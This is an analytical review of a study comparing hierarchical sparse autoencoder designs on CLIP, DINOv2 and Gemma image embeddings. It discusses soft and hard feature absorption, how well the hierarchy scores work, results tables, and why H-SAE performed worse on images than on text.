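$$s_{cc} = \text{Spearman}\big(f_p,\ \max_{c \in C(p)} f_c\big) \text{ on inputs with an active child}$$

Activation implication, $s_{ai}$, is activation coverage.

### Soft absorption

Suppose a "tennis" feature has two children, "racket" and "serve", and the three features fire on six images with these strengths:

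| Image | Tennis | Racket | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In image 6, the parent is off although its child fires, which is hard absorption as Chanin and colleagues described it. Images 2 to 5 show what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, where both fire but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger.

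Activation implication does not detect soft absorption. It is 1 for "racket", because "tennis" fires on all three racket images, and 0.5 for "serve". Activation dominance is 2/3 for "racket" and 0 for "serve". Refinement frequency is 0.8, because a child fires on four of the five images where "tennis" does. The conditional correlation is −1, the lowest possible value. It includes image 6, so it responds to both hard and soft absorption.

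Low dominance can also occur without absorption. Suppose every dog image has the activation $p + 2c$, where $p$ is the "animal" direction, $c$ is the direction that distinguishes dogs from other animals, and both have length one. A faithful SAE then activates "animal" at 1 and "dog" at 2. Dominance is 0, although "dog" has absorbed nothing.

A negative correlation is stronger evidence, but the images themselves could cause it. A close-up of a racket, for instance, shows the racket in detail but little else related to tennis. Grandien and colleagues give the example that a model may be more certain that it sees an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore judge both scores by their averages over many images.

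A probe for the parent's concept could distinguish between the two explanations. If the probe's signal stays constant while the parent feature weakens, and the child's decoder direction makes up the difference, the cause is absorption. If the signal falls too, the image shows less of the parent's concept.

### Results for six kinds of SAE

Grandien and colleagues trained a TopK SAE, both kinds of Matryoshka SAE, an MP-SAE, the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues, and an EWG-SAE. Li and Ren designed the EWG-SAE in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization* to reduce absorption by giving different groups of features different sparsity penalties. The comparison does not include the HSAE of Luo and colleagues or the *Tree SAE*.

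The SAEs had about 6,100 features each and took their inputs from the encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. CLIP and DINOv2 supplied one vector per image, and for these the researchers built each graph on 500,000 images and scored it on another 500,000. Gemma supplied 280 patches per image, so they used only 50,000 images to build each graph and 70,000 to score it. They trained every SAE with three random seeds.

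H-SAE comes with its own graph. For the others, they linked two features if the parent's weighted coverage of the child was at least 0.9. These are the averages for CLIP:

| SAE | Variance unexplained | Features in graph | Parents | Children per parent | Features at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 2,120 | 225 | 13.4 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 168 | 15.8 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 99 | 17.0 | 2 |
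| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,372 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 361 | 16.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 6.1% | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Reconstruction quality is a poor indicator of the hierarchy. Four of the designs leave between 10.7% and 11.5% of the variance unexplained but have very different graphs. MP-SAE, which reconstructs best, has no graph.

The plain TopK SAE did surprisingly well, given that nothing in its training encourages a hierarchy. About a third of its features were in the graph, with good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity. But parents often fired more weakly than their children, their strengths were poorly correlated, and many parents fired when none of their children did. On DINOv2 and Gemma, the graph contained only about 14% of the SAE's features.

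EWG-SAE was no better than TopK and often slightly worse. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries had more consistent activations, but its features were hardly more specific than random, and its child features were hardly more specific than their parents. The smallest nested set had only 96 features, which may have forced each one to cover very different images.

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels had the best overall results. Its parent features usually fired with at least one child, and a third of the features in its CLIP graph were at level 3 or deeper. Grandien and colleagues describe it as the only design with more than two levels. This is roughly true for CLIP, where only 4% of the features in the TopK graph are that deep, but less so for DINOv2, where the shares are 16% for the Matryoshka SAE and 12% for TopK.

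Some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates. About 1,700 features in this SAE's CLIP graph, roughly half, had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The average similarity between siblings was 0.32, compared with 0.02 in the TopK graph. Children were clearly more specific than their parents between levels 1 and 2, but hardly more specific at deeper levels. A near-copy of a parent fires whenever the parent does, which raises the refinement frequency without adding any detail.

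H-SAE had consistent joint firing and frequent refinement, as its design guarantees. But its features were hardly more coherent than random, and almost none of its child features were more specific than their parents.

Soft absorption occurred in every design that had a graph. The average conditional correlation was positive for each design, but many parents in each had a negative correlation. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations may be more useful than a sparser one without them. Someone browsing a graph of concepts can tolerate a parent that fires too weakly, but someone steering a model by adjusting a parent and its children can't.

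### Birds, angels and pools

The nested-sparsity SAE for CLIP has a "birds" feature with kinds of bird as its children. One of them, "chicken", has its own children for roosters, hens and eggs. This hierarchy is sensible under the broad definition, though an egg isn't a kind of chicken. "Birds" also has a child for angels, probably because their wings and feathers make them look like birds.

Another parent, "pool", has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look different, but CLIP may group them because it learned from captions and English uses "pool" for all three. The grouping seems to describe CLIP correctly, because CLIP places these images close together, but it would be wrong in a taxonomy of things. Looking for the same group in DINOv2, which learned without text, would test the caption explanation.

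The sibling similarity score is unlikely to detect this error because it relies on the encoder's own embeddings. If CLIP places billiard tables near swimming pools, the two will also score well as siblings. Scoring CLIP's graphs with DINOv2's embeddings would be a more independent test.

Other groups make less sense. One parent feature fires mostly on birds in flight against an open sky, and its children include features for the moon and plants, which suggests that the features fire together because their subjects share a background. To avoid this problem, Wittenmayer and colleagues designed the linking rule for patches, but Grandien and colleagues apply it to whole images for CLIP and DINOv2.

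### What the scores can miss

For every design except H-SAE, the linking rule and activation implication both measure coverage, so a high implication score is almost guaranteed. Testing on new images removes chance links but not this overlap between the rule and the score. The rule also excludes any pair with severe hard absorption, so the scores don't measure how many true links are missing. The ranking of the designs is more reliable, because it stayed much the same when the researchers changed the threshold, and the main trends held when they linked features by masked cosine similarity.

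A false parent could pass most of the tests. The meaningless dense feature in *Tree SAE* covers its children perfectly. It would count as very general because it fires on a mixture of inputs, and with enough children, at least one would nearly always be active. Sibling similarity is the only structural score that would be likely to detect it. Grandien and colleagues remove parents with more than about 300 children, but a false parent can have fewer.

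They checked the structural scores on ImageNet's own hierarchy, where 94% of the links passed the abstractness test. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a mixture of several groups of images is, on average, never more coherent than the groups themselves. If we put unrelated categories such as tulips, trucks and trombones under one parent, each child would almost certainly be more coherent than the parent, and all three links would pass.

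The similarity of 0.86 between ImageNet siblings also needs a baseline. For CLIP, two features picked at random have a similarity of 0.61 in the TopK SAE and 0.85 in the H-SAE, so a score well above chance for one SAE can be no better than chance for another.

A shuffled hierarchy would be a useful control. Zhang and colleagues used one with a language model, replacing the true children in each WordNet family with children from other families. Their two main statistics were stronger for the real hierarchy than for any of the 500 shuffled versions, but another plausible statistic was not (p = 0.108). The same test on ImageNet would show which visual scores depend on children being grouped under the correct parent.

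Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings can't replace human judgement and recommend inspecting the graphs as well. The trends were similar for all three encoders, which suggests that training matters more than the encoder. But their results cover only images, and SAEs for text may behave differently.

### Why H-SAE did better on text

The poor result for H-SAE only partly conflicts with what Muchane and colleagues found for Gemma 2-2B. Their absorption and translation tests on text measured mainly the parent features, and their evidence for the child features consisted of selected examples. On images, the parents also made some sense, but the children had no clear meaning. One parent fired on scenes of nature and pollution, and another on kitchens and living rooms.

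The settings were also very different:

| | Text | Images (CLIP and DINOv2) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level features | 8,000 or 16,000 in the examples | 361 |
| Average firing rate of a top-level feature | 0.2% to 0.4% | 9% |
| Dimensions per expert | 4 | 16 |
| Training vectors | 1 billion | about 2 million |
| Training updates | about 120,000 | about 6,000 |

Grandien and colleagues kept the total number of features equal across designs, which left H-SAE with only 361 parents. With 32 parents active on each image, the average parent fires on about one image in eleven, so it probably groups loosely related images that its 16 children can't divide neatly. H-SAE also received about a tenth as many updates as most of the other designs, though it saw each image more often. We estimated the firing rates and update counts from the published settings, assuming two million training images.

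The comparison also puts H-SAE at a disadvantage because its graph includes every feature, while the other graphs include only features that passed the coverage threshold and the later clean-up. When the researchers skipped parts of that clean-up, some scores for the other designs fell.

The abstractness score for H-SAE is oddly low. Each parent activates at most one child at a time, so the children divide up the parent's images. If features were only on or off, the children would on average be at least as coherent as the parent. The low score must therefore come from the firing strengths, or from how the score handles them. H-SAE allows slightly negative strengths. If these are still present when the score rescales strengths to the range 0 to 1, every image on which a child does not fire gets a small positive weight. With a minimum of −0.005 and a maximum of 1, these images could together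 count about as much as those on which the child fires, which would make any child look random.

Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, because even the images that activated some children most strongly had nothing obvious in common. Using one vector per picture can't fully explain the problem either, since H-SAE had similar problems on Gemma's patches. The geometry of the embeddings may matter too. When Muchane and colleagues trained an H-SAE on Gemma's output word vectors, it learned meaningless features unless they first whitened the vectors, which makes all directions vary equally and independently. Grandien and colleagues only centred and normalised the image embeddings.

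Training an H-SAE with several thousand top-level features on many more image patches would show whether the small number of parents is the cause. Scoring the children of the Gemma 2-2B H-SAE with text embeddings would show whether those children are really better than the ones for images.
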